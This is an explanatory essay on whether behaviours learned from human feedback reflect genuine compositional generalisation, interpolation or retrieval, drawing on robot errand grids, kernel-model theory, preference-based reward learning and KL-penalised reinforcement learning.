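# Learning new behaviours from human feedback: telling generalisation from recombination

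## What counts as a new behaviour?

Learning from human feedback is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. The system makes an attempt, a person rates it or picks the better of two attempts, and training then makes attempts of the preferred kind more likely. Researchers first used the method on simple simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training most language models.

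Systems trained on human feedback sometimes do things that appear nowhere in the data people judged. For example, a language model whose raters worked almost entirely in English can follow some instructions in French. The training may have taught it something general, it may have combined a few similar examples, or it may already have had the ability before the feedback training. To choose between these explanations, we first need to specify what the behaviour is supposed to be new compared with.

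### The usual order of training

Engineers call the trained system a policy, a rule that turns a situation into an action. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is text. Many research robots now run on vision-language-action models, which *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) defines as policies that map camera images and a written instruction to movements. A policy's actions usually depend partly on chance, so the same prompt can lead to a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next. A policy can therefore be capable of a behaviour that it hardly ever produces.

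Language models are normally trained in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for one family of models. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. They then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and after that on long documents. The result is called the base model. It next learned to imitate example responses, and then trained on pairs of better and worse responses. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and, for much of the material, a program checks the answers.

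*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the same order for the field at large and places human feedback at the step that compares responses. It also shows how much the later stages change the style of a model's answers. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B supplies the right name and then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, answers in two sentences, a new way of presenting a fact that the pretrained model could already supply.

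*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and influential case with human judges. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. About 40 contractors then ranked outputs from the resulting models, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

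Robots are trained in a similar way. According to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), most of these models learn from recorded examples, first from broad collections of human and robot demonstrations and then from data for the particular robot or task. Engineers who use feedback usually add it after this training. In a before-and-after comparison, "base model" therefore means the model just before the stage under discussion. A robot policy that has imitated thousands of demonstrations still counts as the base model if the question is what the feedback added.

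### Three meanings of "unseen"

A behaviour may be new in three senses. It may be missing from the examples the model imitated, it may never have been rewarded because it never appeared among the attempts that people or programs judged, or the base model may never have produced it, however many times it was sampled. People easily confuse these senses, and a behaviour can be new in one but not in another.

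Reinforcement learning regularly produces rewarded behaviour that nobody demonstrated. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, explains that a model making its own attempts can happen on a strategy absent from the demonstrations, such as an extra verification step, which the update then reinforces. But the model must already have been able to produce that strategy. In the same account's measurements, training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three points.

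InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback, is a case of the opposite kind. Questions about code and instructions in languages other than English made up a tiny minority of its fine-tuning data, yet it could reliably answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had generalised the notion of following instructions. They also report that GPT-3 could do these tasks with more careful prompting, and that it answered their sample question about code correctly about half the time. So GPT-3 already had the knowledge of code and French, and feedback seems to have added the habit of using it when instructed. The evidence is thin even for that, since the team picked the prompts by hand and did not measure the effect.

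Whether the base model ever produced a behaviour is the hardest of the three to settle. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) worked with small language models and an automatic reward. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One rotates the string by one place, and the other adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Qu taught three models each operation separately, then gave them 150 problems that mixed the two, with 64 attempts at each. None of the models solved any of the problems. After reinforcement learning, two of them still solved none, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, got 48% right on the first attempt.

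The training logs show that this ability was not entirely new. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once, though these were separate from the test problems. Its 9,600 failed attempts on the test problems are statistically compatible with an average success rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. "Never produced by the base model" therefore always means "not within this many attempts, on these problems".

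Researchers still disagree about how often reinforcement learning goes beyond what was already in the model, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which surveys work on automatic rewards. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) links the answer to the model's starting point, finding that new combinations emerge only when the model already has the separate skills.

### Four explanations

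When a system does something its training set lacks, the explanation that credits it with the least ability is retrieval, in which the policy finds the most similar case it trained on and repeats what it did there. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026), in *Beyond Mimicry*, treat this as the characteristic weakness of systems that learn by imitation. Retrieval can succeed when the old action happens to suit the new case.

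Interpolation blends the responses to several similar cases. A robot that has learned to put a cup down at two spots on a table may manage a third spot between them just by blending the two movements.

Compositional generalisation means applying a rule for combining known skills to a combination that never came up in training. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the test conditions exactly. Write P for the set of primitive skills (those treated as indivisible), R for the rules that combine them, and C for the combinations. A fair test requires

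- P_test ⊆ P_train and R_test ⊆ R_train, so that every part and every rule is familiar;
- C_train ∩ C_test = ∅, so that no combination is.

A model that has learned to translate "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" into sequences of commands should also be able to translate "jump twice and turn left".

The last explanation is a new primitive, a skill that the system could not have built from the ones it had. In Qu's experiment, models that had learned only the rotation, and had never met the addition, scored zero on the mixed problems both before and after reinforcement learning. They had no successes for the reward to reinforce. It is hard to say what counts as a primitive, though. After training on 300 worked examples of mixed problems, such models solved a few, and reinforcement learning raised their first-attempt success to between 17% and 40%. Yet before reinforcement learning,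 they had almost always failed when asked to perform the addition alone. They had apparently learned it as part of the combinations and could not perform it separately.

Compositional generalisation is a kind of recombination, so it is misleading to contrast generalisation with "mere recombination". Compositional generalisation combines known parts using a rule that works for any of them, whereas a blend works only near the examples it draws on.

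A single success rarely shows whether a robot has generalised or only recombined behaviours it already knew. *MESA* (2026), a set of robot tests, includes the unseen task "put the apple on the plate", built from the familiar tasks "put the apple on the tray" and "put the cheese on the plate". A robot that has learned a general rule will succeed, but so might one that blends the two familiar tasks. *MESA* also includes "put the cup in the left side of the dish drainer" for robots that have practised only the right side. A robot that relies on the closest match from its practice will fail this task.

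### A robot with 36 errands

A hypothetical robot knows six objects and six destinations, which makes 36 possible errands. People judge its attempts at 24 of them and hold out the other 12.

| | tray | bowl | shelf | drawer | sink | box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | judged | judged | held out | judged | judged | held out |
| apple | held out | judged | held out | judged | judged | judged |
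| sponge | held out | held out | judged | judged | judged | judged |
| phone | judged | held out | judged | judged | held out | judged |
| spoon | judged | judged | judged | held out | judged | held out |
| bottle | judged | judged | judged | held out | held out | judged |

Every object appears in four judged errands, and so does every destination. Nobody has demonstrated the 12 unjudged errands either. The remaining check is to run the robot on them many times before the feedback starts. If it already gets the cup to the shelf on one attempt in fifty, later success on that errand means that feedback made an existing ability reliable, and we have to look to the earlier training to explain where the ability came from.

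If those runs find nothing and the robot works by retrieval, it will fail at nearly all of the 12. Its failures will be recognisable because it will carry out errands that judges have approved instead of the ones it was given. For example, when told to put the cup on the shelf, it will put the cup in the bowl.

If the robot is interpolating, it should succeed at some new errands and fail at others. Suppose the shelf stands between the bowl and the drawer. The robot has approved movements for taking the cup to the bowl and to the drawer, so a blend of the two will bring the cup close enough to the shelf. But the box stands alone at the far end of the bench and the spoon resembles none of the other objects, so the robot has no similar movements to blend when taking the spoon to the box, and it will probably miss.

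If the robot has a general rule, its success on the held-out errand will depend on how well it does each part, not on the neighbouring errands. Suppose it grasps the spoon on 90% of attempts and gets what it holds into the drawer on 80%. If the two steps fail independently, it should complete the held-out errand on about 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of attempts, the same rate as for a judged errand with equally hard parts. Its failures will follow the rows and columns of the grid, so a robot that handles spoons badly will do so in every errand that involves one.

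Almost nothing in the 12 requires a new primitive, because the design supplies every part. The bottle could be an exception. If it fits into the drawer only when laid flat, and none of the 24 judged errands involved laying anything flat, a robot that can only recombine its judged skills will fail. If the robot succeeds, laying the bottle flat may be a new primitive, or it may be something the base model could already do, which would need a closer look.

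Two teams have run smaller grids, both with demonstrations in place of human judgements. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, used four coloured cubes and four plates in the same colours. They demonstrated only the four same-colour pairs and held out the other 12. In simulation, three models that they fully fine-tuned in the standard way succeeded on about 99 to 100% of the demonstrated pairs and 1 to 8% of the others. A real arm succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts on the demonstrated pairs and 9 of 60 on the others. When told to put the blue cube on the green plate, it put the cube on the blue plate, which is the error expected from retrieval. With extra training on changed instructions for the same scene, the arm succeeded in 43 of the 60. The design makes this error likely, since each cube only ever went to one plate and the policy could ignore the word for the plate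 and still match every demonstration. In the 6-by-6 grid, each object has four approved destinations, so a robot that ignored the destination would fail most of its judged errands.

Success on held-out pairs depends a good deal on how many pairs the training covers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, also worked with four objects and four containers, and made sure that each appeared in training at least once. Small training sets still did badly on the held-out pairs, and success levelled off once demonstrations covered about 8 of the 16 pairs. In a longer task with 64 combinations, training on 4, 8 and 16 of them gave held-out success of about 1%, 24% and 82%. By that standard, 24 pairs out of 36 is generous coverage. But generous coverage would raise success under either explanation, because it gives a rule more evidence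 and a blend more neighbours. A high total on the 12 held-out pairs would therefore do little to tell the two explanations apart, though the pattern across the cells might.

With 36 errands, people could check the rest. With a thousand objects and a thousand destinations, there are a million errands, and Ouyang and colleagues already call it prohibitively expensive to have humans supervise every task a language model performs. What people should expect on the unchecked errands then depends on how the robot managed the tested ones. If it retrieves, they have no reason to trust it beyond the errands they tested. If it interpolates, they have some reason to trust it on similar errands. Testing the parts and inferring the combinations makes sense only if the robot has a general rule. An average score does not show which kind of robot it is. Gavenski and colleagues point out that an agent with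 90% accuracy may be replaying familiar cases and failing badly on new ones.

A general rule also applies to errands that nobody wants. Taking the phone to the sink is one of the 12 held-out errands, so no judge has ever rated it. A robot that retrieves would probably leave the phone on the tray, while one that has learned to combine any object with any destination will drop it in the water if told to. Gavenski and colleagues warn that recombination can produce harmful behaviours that no one demonstrated. InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions, which its developers had chosen to allow. When explicitly asked for toxic text, it wrote text far more toxic than GPT-3's.

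## When is a new combination more than interpolation?

A robot that has practised putting a cup down at two spots on a table interpolates when it puts the cup down between them. The convex hull extends this idea of "between" to any number of training examples. If each example is a point, the hull is the set of all weighted averages of those points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. By this definition, a model interpolates when a new case falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside.

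Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that the definition is little help in judging how well modern systems generalise, because almost every new case falls outside the hull. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull of N earlier points tends to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. Although the theorem describes a limit, putting d = 100 into the formula gives a rough threshold of about 11 trillion examples. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs, have 3,072 dimensions.

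A trained network compares images by a list of internal numbers, called a representation, rather than by raw pixels. New images might still lie between the old ones in that representation. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a network pretrained on photographs, which represents each image by 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, at least 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 numbers, the share dropped to 14% for handwritten digits and to 1% or less for two sets of photographs.

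Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argues that even this is the wrong space to examine. He trained image classifiers with 128 numbers in their last hidden layer, then trained a second network to compress those numbers and reconstruct them. Compressing them to eight numbers, or even four, preserved the classifiers' accuracy, and most test images did lie inside the hull in that compressed space.

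Compression can make extrapolation look like interpolation, though. No corner of a cube lies inside the hull of the other corners, but Balestriero and colleagues found that eight common methods of drawing high-dimensional cubes in two dimensions put some corners there. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that the compressed numbers keep the information the classifier needs, but not that they preserve the original geometry. He also found that a test image's closeness to training images predicted accuracy better than whether it was inside or outside the hull.

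Whether a case counts as interpolation depends on the representation, which is especially clear for combinations. Suppose an engineer describes each errand by a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for the object and a 1 for the destination. Every errand is then a corner of a hypercube, so any held-out errand falls outside the convex hull of the others and doesn't count as interpolation, however easy it is.

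### Familiar parts, unfamiliar combinations

Another definition avoids this geometry and depends on which values occurred in training. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes each example by a set of factors, such as size, shape and colour. Its condition for compositional generalisation is the same as Fu and Liu's for skills: familiar parts must appear in unfamiliar combinations. A small blue cube qualifies if the training images included small objects, blue objects and cubes, but no small blue cubes. The condition still depends on someone's choice of factors, since a small blue cube is a combination only if the description separates size, colour and shape.

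Philosophical interest in such cases owes much to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thinking requires symbols with a grammar, a "language of thought". Two of their arguments still shape the tests. The first, systematicity, is that the ability to handle some combinations brings others with it, as a person who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". The second, productivity, is that a limited stock of parts yields an unlimited number of thoughts. Researchers usually test systematicity with new combinations of familiar parts, and productivity with sequences longer than any in training. Like a longer sequence, a value the system has not encountered, such as a seventh object for a robot trained on six, takes it beyond its training range.

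*Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, an experiment in which a network reads a command in a small artificial language and must produce the matching sequence of actions. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019), recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, were almost perfect when the commands were split at random into training and test sets. They did very badly when the test required longer action sequences than those in training, or when they had to combine a word learned only in isolation with other words.

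The networks saw "walk", "run" and "look" in all sorts of commands but saw "jump" only by itself, and then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". This may not be a fair test of systematicity. A person who hears that "dax" is a verb knows how to use it in a sentence, but the networks were never told that "jump" works like "walk". According to *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019), they had memorised biases that were in the training set. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) also argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

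Lake and Baroni had already criticised their first tests. With Loula, in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), they instead tested new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". The networks generalised considerably more, but the team still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules of composition. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* describes a later network that processed word order and word meaning separately and did much better on the "jump" test than other recurrent networks. The original failure was therefore due to particular designs and training data, not to a limit on neural networks in general.

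### How far from the training examples?

Some new combinations are further from the training data than others. An object described by three factors may share two of them with its closest training example, or only one. Camposampiero and colleagues found that earlier studies had used both kinds of test, which makes their results hard to compare. They therefore define a compositional similarity index, c, as the smallest number of factors that a test item may share with its closest training example. With I factors in all, the index gives a ladder of difficulty:

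- at c = 0, the test includes values that never occurred in training, which they call extrapolation;
- at c = 1, every test item shares at least one factor with some training example, but some share no more than that;
- from c = 2 to c = I − 1, test items are closer to the training data but still new as combinations;
- at c = I, the combinations themselves are familiar.

In the size, shape and colour example, the training set at c = 2 contains small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects, and only the small blue cube is missing. A network that stores "small cube" as a single feature can succeed by adding "blue" to it. At c = 1, the training set may contain no small cubes, in which case a network fails unless it represents size and shape separately.

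Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 image models on labelled examples, with no human feedback or reward, while holding the amount and variety of training data fixed. None generalised properly at c = 0, and nearly all were perfect at c = I. In between, accuracy mostly rose with c. On two of the six datasets, most models scored close to 100% at the intermediate levels but did poorly at c = 1. These models could recombine features, but only features that still mixed several factors.

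Building structure into a standard model by giving each factor its own sub-network raised its held-out accuracy on a set of visual puzzles from 11% to 76%. The modified model had several times as many parameters, however, and the designers had specified the factors themselves. Robot errands with one object and one destination have only two factors, so c = 1 is the only compositional level they can be used to test.

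### Adding up the parts

A model can fill in missing combinations without representing any relation between their parts. Suppose it predicts a judge's score for an errand by giving the object one number and the destination another, then adding them:

- s(object, destination) = a(object) + b(destination).

Three known scores are then enough to fix a fourth. In the robot's grid of 36 errands, for example, the prediction for the missing cup-to-shelf errand is

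- s(cup, shelf) = s(cup, drawer) + s(sponge, shelf) − s(sponge, drawer).

Because of the minus sign, this is not a weighted average of known cases, so it counts as extrapolation under the geometric definition, even though the model has only added two numbers. The additive model is therefore a useful baseline. If it can predict the held-out results, those results are not evidence of anything more sophisticated.

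Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, point out that even a linear model automatically handles new combinations of features once it has learned the value of each one. They also trained neural networks to add up three handwritten digits. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results was accurate on combinations it had never seen, while one that took in all three images together did much worse. Networks with the separate design could also handle pairs of characters that had each appeared in training only once, provided they had memorised those examples.

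Addition fails when the answer depends on how the parts relate. Suppose the task is to say whether a cube and a plate have the same colour, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The training set contains red-red (1), red-blue (0) and blue-red (0). The additive model must then predict

- s(blue, blue) = s(blue, red) + s(red, blue) − s(red, red) = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

The correct answer is 1. The model has learned that blue lowers the score in either position, so two blues lower it twice.

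But those three examples do not determine the answer either. "The colours match" fits all of them, but so does "both are red", which gives 0 for blue-blue, so a system that answered 0 would have made a reasonable inference. For a fair test, the other pairs must be enough to identify the rule. With four colours, the training set could include every pair except blue-blue, giving three matches and twelve mismatches. "Both are red" no longer fits, since green-green and yellow-yellow also score 1. The additive model is still wrong, because its least-squares fit to these 15 examples predicts −1/3 for blue-blue. With n colours the prediction is −1/(n − 1), which gets closer to 0 as colours are added but never reaches 1.

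### What a fixed representation can learn

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) proves a general version of this limit for kernel models. A kernel model keeps its representation fixed and learns only how to weigh training examples by their similarity to a new case. Some neural networks behave almost the same way because their internal representations hardly change during training. The proof assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so red-blue is as similar to red-green as it is to yellow-blue.

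For an input with components z₁ and z₂, such a model's output on a training pair has the form

- f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The last term is specific to that pair and lets the model memorise any answer, including the answers for matching colours. A held-out pair has no such term because it was not in the training data, which leaves f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). The model can therefore fit the training data perfectly and still be purely additive on every new pair.

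It is hard to guess which tasks a kernel model can extend to new combinations. It can learn to put new pairs of items in order, because it can give each item a rank and subtract. But it cannot learn which items belong to the same group and extend that to new pairs, because adding or subtracting separate scores for two items can't determine whether they share a group. When a combination has three or more components, the model can also use familiar pairs within it, so it can do somewhat more.

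Even when addition is the right rule, memorisation can distort a model's predictions for new pairs. In what Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorisation leak, some of the answer ends up in the pair-specific term, which is missing at test time, so the predictions shrink towards zero. In one of their examples, where items have values from −4 to 4 and every training pair includes a 0, predictions are two-thirds of their true size, so a new pair worth 3 + 3 = 6 would get a prediction of 4. They found the same shrinkage in image networks trained on sums, although the theory did not predict its exact size. A low score on held-out combinations therefore does not prove that the model failed to find the rule.

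Networks that change their representations during training can get past the additive limit. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained small networks on the grouping task, in which A matching B and B matching C implies that A matches C. Networks whose representations barely changed failed on the new pairs, as the theory predicts. Those that learned new features succeeded because they came to treat members of the same group identically. An internal unit that responded to A with B and to B with C also responded to A with C.

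### Different steps, same result

A sequence of steps can be new even though its overall effect is familiar. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, call two sequences composition equivalent when they turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Two of their string functions are "filter", which keeps only the vowels, and "mode", which returns the most common letter. Applying both to "banana" gives "a" in either order. A model that practised one order could pass a test on the other by something closer to retrieval than to composition, because it had already learned the overall function.

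Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers, the networks behind current language models, on worked examples with no human feedback or reward. "Direct" models learned to produce only the final output of a sequence of functions, while "step-by-step" models also learned the intermediate results. In one experiment, every function was a random one-to-one lookup table, so different sequences almost never had the same overall effect. On new sequences of two to six functions, the direct models scored zero and the step-by-step models were nearly perfect. When the team padded the sequences with a function that does nothing, the direct models also became nearly perfect, because a sequence now counted as new even if it differed from a training sequence only in where the padding was.

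With the string functions, the direct models' accuracy on new sequences rose from near zero, when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, to between 70% and 80% when all of them did. Partial overlap also raised accuracy. The team had counted two sequences as equivalent if they agreed on at least 1% of inputs. When it raised that threshold to 95%, the test with no equivalents could include sequences that partly overlapped with training, and accuracy on it rose to about 84%.

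The other factor they studied is module coverage, meaning how closely the positions and neighbours of each function in training match those in the test. For positions, they measure the mismatch as

- D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ D_KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ)),

where k is the length of the sequence, Tⱼ is the function in position j, and D_KL is a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, equal to zero when they match. Accuracy fell steadily as D_pos grew, for the direct and step-by-step models alike. A function that had never come first in training could cause trouble when it came first in the test, even though the model had seen it many times. The step-by-step models' near-perfect scores therefore depended on good coverage, and they too did worse when sequences differed much in length from those in training.

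Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a pretrained language model, to predict the outputs of programs from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that computed the same functions, but barely improved for functions without such equivalents. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern. The result is harder to interpret than the laboratory results because the real programs also differed in length and structure. The team does not claim that equivalence explains the whole gap, but they make a good case for their proposal that a combination should count as unseen only if its overall function is new.

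### A difference of degree or of kind?

Some researchers see rule-like behaviour as one end of a continuous scale. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) studied networks that judge whether two symbols, each a random list of numbers, are the same. They trained the networks on labelled pairs built from a limited set of symbols and tested them on new ones. They used a single setting to vary how much a network's internal representations changed during training, and they call greater change richer learning. Richer networks needed far fewer training symbols, and the length of the lists hardly affected their accuracy. For the least rich networks, the number of training symbols needed could grow with the square of that length. Tong and Pehlevan compare this to a range in animals, some of which seem to grasp sameness while others slowly learn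 from superficial cues.

They also show how ordinary network weights can implement something very close to a rule. One simple solution adds up the numbers in each symbol, giving totals t₁ and t₂, and then computes

- |t₁ + t₂| − ρ|t₁ − t₂|,

answering "same" if the result is positive. For identical symbols the second term vanishes, so the answer is right for essentially any symbol, familiar or not. For different symbols the answer is right with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is about 94% when ρ = 10 and over 99% when ρ = 100. The "rule" gets more reliable as one weight grows, with no point at which it suddenly becomes a rule.

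Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the difference was one of kind, because they held that a system either has symbols with a grammar or lacks them. They argued that a good explanation of thought has to show why systematic behaviour follows from how the mind is built, so it is not enough for a network to behave systematically after suitable training. On this view, a network that matches colours correctly after such training has only imitated what a symbolic system would do because of how it is built.

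The kernel theory gives the second view some support without assuming a language of thought. As long as the representation stays fixed, a purely additive model will not learn to match new pairs of colours, however many examples it gets, so matching them takes a different kind of solution. Tong and Pehlevan also report a result that fits poorly with their own picture of a continuous scale. A network could in principle show some marks of rule-like behaviour without others, such as learning quickly but being easily disrupted by irrelevant detail, but they never observed such a mixture.

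Larger networks show some evidence of intermediate cases. When Lippl and Stachenfeld gave the grouping task to an image network, it failed completely on new pairs if the two digits lay on top of each other, and improved gradually as the digits moved apart. The network might have partly learned the rule, or it might have learned the rule fully but not always been able to tell the digits apart. Its overall accuracy would look much the same either way.

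## How can human feedback teach a behaviour that nobody demonstrated?

People can often recognise a behaviour that they could not perform. Hopper is a simulated robot made of a single jointed leg, so nobody can show it a backflip with their own body, but anyone can watch two clips of Hopper and say which looks more like a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) turned these choices into a training method, and InstructGPT later followed the same general plan.

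### From clips to rewards

Hopper's policy started as an untrained network, so its first movements were random. Three processes then ran side by side:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The software takes pairs of clips from these attempts, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or declines to compare them.
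3. The software fits a reward model to the comparisons collected so far, and this model supplies the predicted reward for the policy's next attempts.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, based on what the policy observed and what it did. Adding up these numbers gives a total for the clip, R₁ for the first and R₂ for the second. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the two totals into a prediction of the person's choice:

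- P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal totals give a prediction of 50%. If the first clip is ahead by 1, the prediction is 73%, and if it is ahead by 3, it is 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win. Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights to minimise

- loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred)],

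where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and a tie makes both of them one half. Since people sometimes slip even on easy comparisons, the team also assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random. Only the gap between the totals affects the prediction, so a reward means something only in comparison with the reward for other behaviour.

The reward model makes the method practical because people judged less than 1% of what the policies did and the model scored the rest. The team trained several reward models at once and mostly asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, though on some tasks this worked less well than picking pairs at random.

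Members of the team compared pairs of clips, each about 1.5 seconds long, to teach three behaviours that had no ready-made reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, a policy learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars for much of the time, although it had trouble when the background changed.

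### What the backflip shows

Human feedback can teach a backflip even though a random policy is very unlikely to do one by chance, because the judge doesn't need to see a complete backflip. The judge can compare two failed attempts and prefer the one that tips further backwards. Training then produces more attempts of that kind for the judge to choose from.

Christiano and colleagues saw this process when contractors judged ordinary play in Enduro, though they do not describe the intermediate stages of the backflip. Enduro awards points for passing cars, but random driving rarely passes any, so a policy trained on the game's score learns slowly. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and a policy trained on their choices did better than one trained on the score with a comparable algorithm. Rewarding partial progress in this way is called reward shaping, and it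 leads the policy towards behaviour it would rarely reach by chance.

Shaping works only if judges can recognise progress. The policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level of Qbert, another Atari game. The team suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to judge.

Nobody demonstrated the backflip, and the policy had no earlier training that could have taught it the skill, so the experiment is good evidence that feedback can teach something new. But the judges compared clips of the same behaviour they were trying to teach, and training rewarded it directly, so the experiment is not evidence that the policy generalised. Christiano and colleagues did not test Hopper on any held-out behaviour, such as a forward flip.

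The reward model generalised to some extent, since it scored many moments that no person had judged. But those moments came from the same policies as the judged clips, and people kept comparing new clips as the policy changed. The model might therefore have scored the unjudged moments just by interpolating between judged clips.

### Feedback on a pretrained model

With a language model, feedback starts from a policy that can already do a great deal. Engineers usually want to keep those abilities, so they reward the policy for good responses and penalise it for drifting from the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the goal as maximising

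- E[r(y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r(y) is the reward for a response y, π is the policy and π₀ is the base model. D_KL measures how far the policy has moved from the base model, and β sets the price of moving. With no penalty, the best possible policy would give only the highest-scoring response, over and over. With the penalty, the best policy is

- π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The response's probability under the base model is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula for human preferences and for automatic rewards, which differ only in where r comes from.

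Suppose a behaviour has a probability of one in a million under the base model, and its reward is 1.5 higher than the reward for anything else the model might do. With β = 0.1, the behaviour gains a factor of exp(1.5/0.1) = exp(15), or about 3.3 million, over the alternatives. Its weight is then about 3.27 against 1 for everything else combined, so its final probability is

- 3.27 / (3.27 + 1) ≈ 0.77.

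If the base model shows the behaviour in one sample per million on average, 100,000 samples have only a 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 9.5% chance of including it even once. The best policy would show it in about three samples out of four. Even a large sampling test of the base model can therefore miss a behaviour that would be common under the best policy.

A behaviour with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. That rarely matters for language models, since they normally give every possible next token at least some probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the base model can produce every output. Under that assumption, the base model could also produce any proof or poem of finite length, so it is not very informative to say that a behaviour was already possible. It is more informative to say how improbable the behaviour was and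 whether training had any practical way of reaching it.

### Reaching a behaviour that never appeared

The formula describes the best policy, but training may not find it. Reinforcement learning works from the responses the policy produces. In the example, if training drew 100,000 responses from an unchanged base model, the rare behaviour would have about a 90% chance of never appearing, and so of never earning a reward.

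The policy changes during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a KL penalty the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. A response that is almost impossible at the start may be fairly likely halfway through training.

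Reward shaping can teach a behaviour that the base model almost never completes, because it rewards partial progress. Suppose a behaviour takes six steps in a row, and the base model has a 1 in 10 chance of getting each step right. Its chance of getting all six right is one in a million. But one attempt in ten gets the first step right, so judges who prefer attempts that go further can reward some attempts from the beginning. Once the model gets each of the first three steps right 90% of the time, its chance of completing the behaviour is 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 1 in 1,400. Another 100,000 attempts would then include about 73 complete examples, which training could reward directly.

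A behaviour can also become more likely without being attempted in training, because the same weights produce all of the policy's behaviour. The robot with 36 errands, for example, would get the spoon to the drawer on about 72% of attempts if it had a general rule. Before feedback, it might have grasped the spoon on only 2% of attempts and got what it held into the drawer 5% of the time, completing the errand about once in 1,000 attempts. Feedback on other errands could raise that rate to 72% by strengthening both skills, even if the robot never tried this errand during training.

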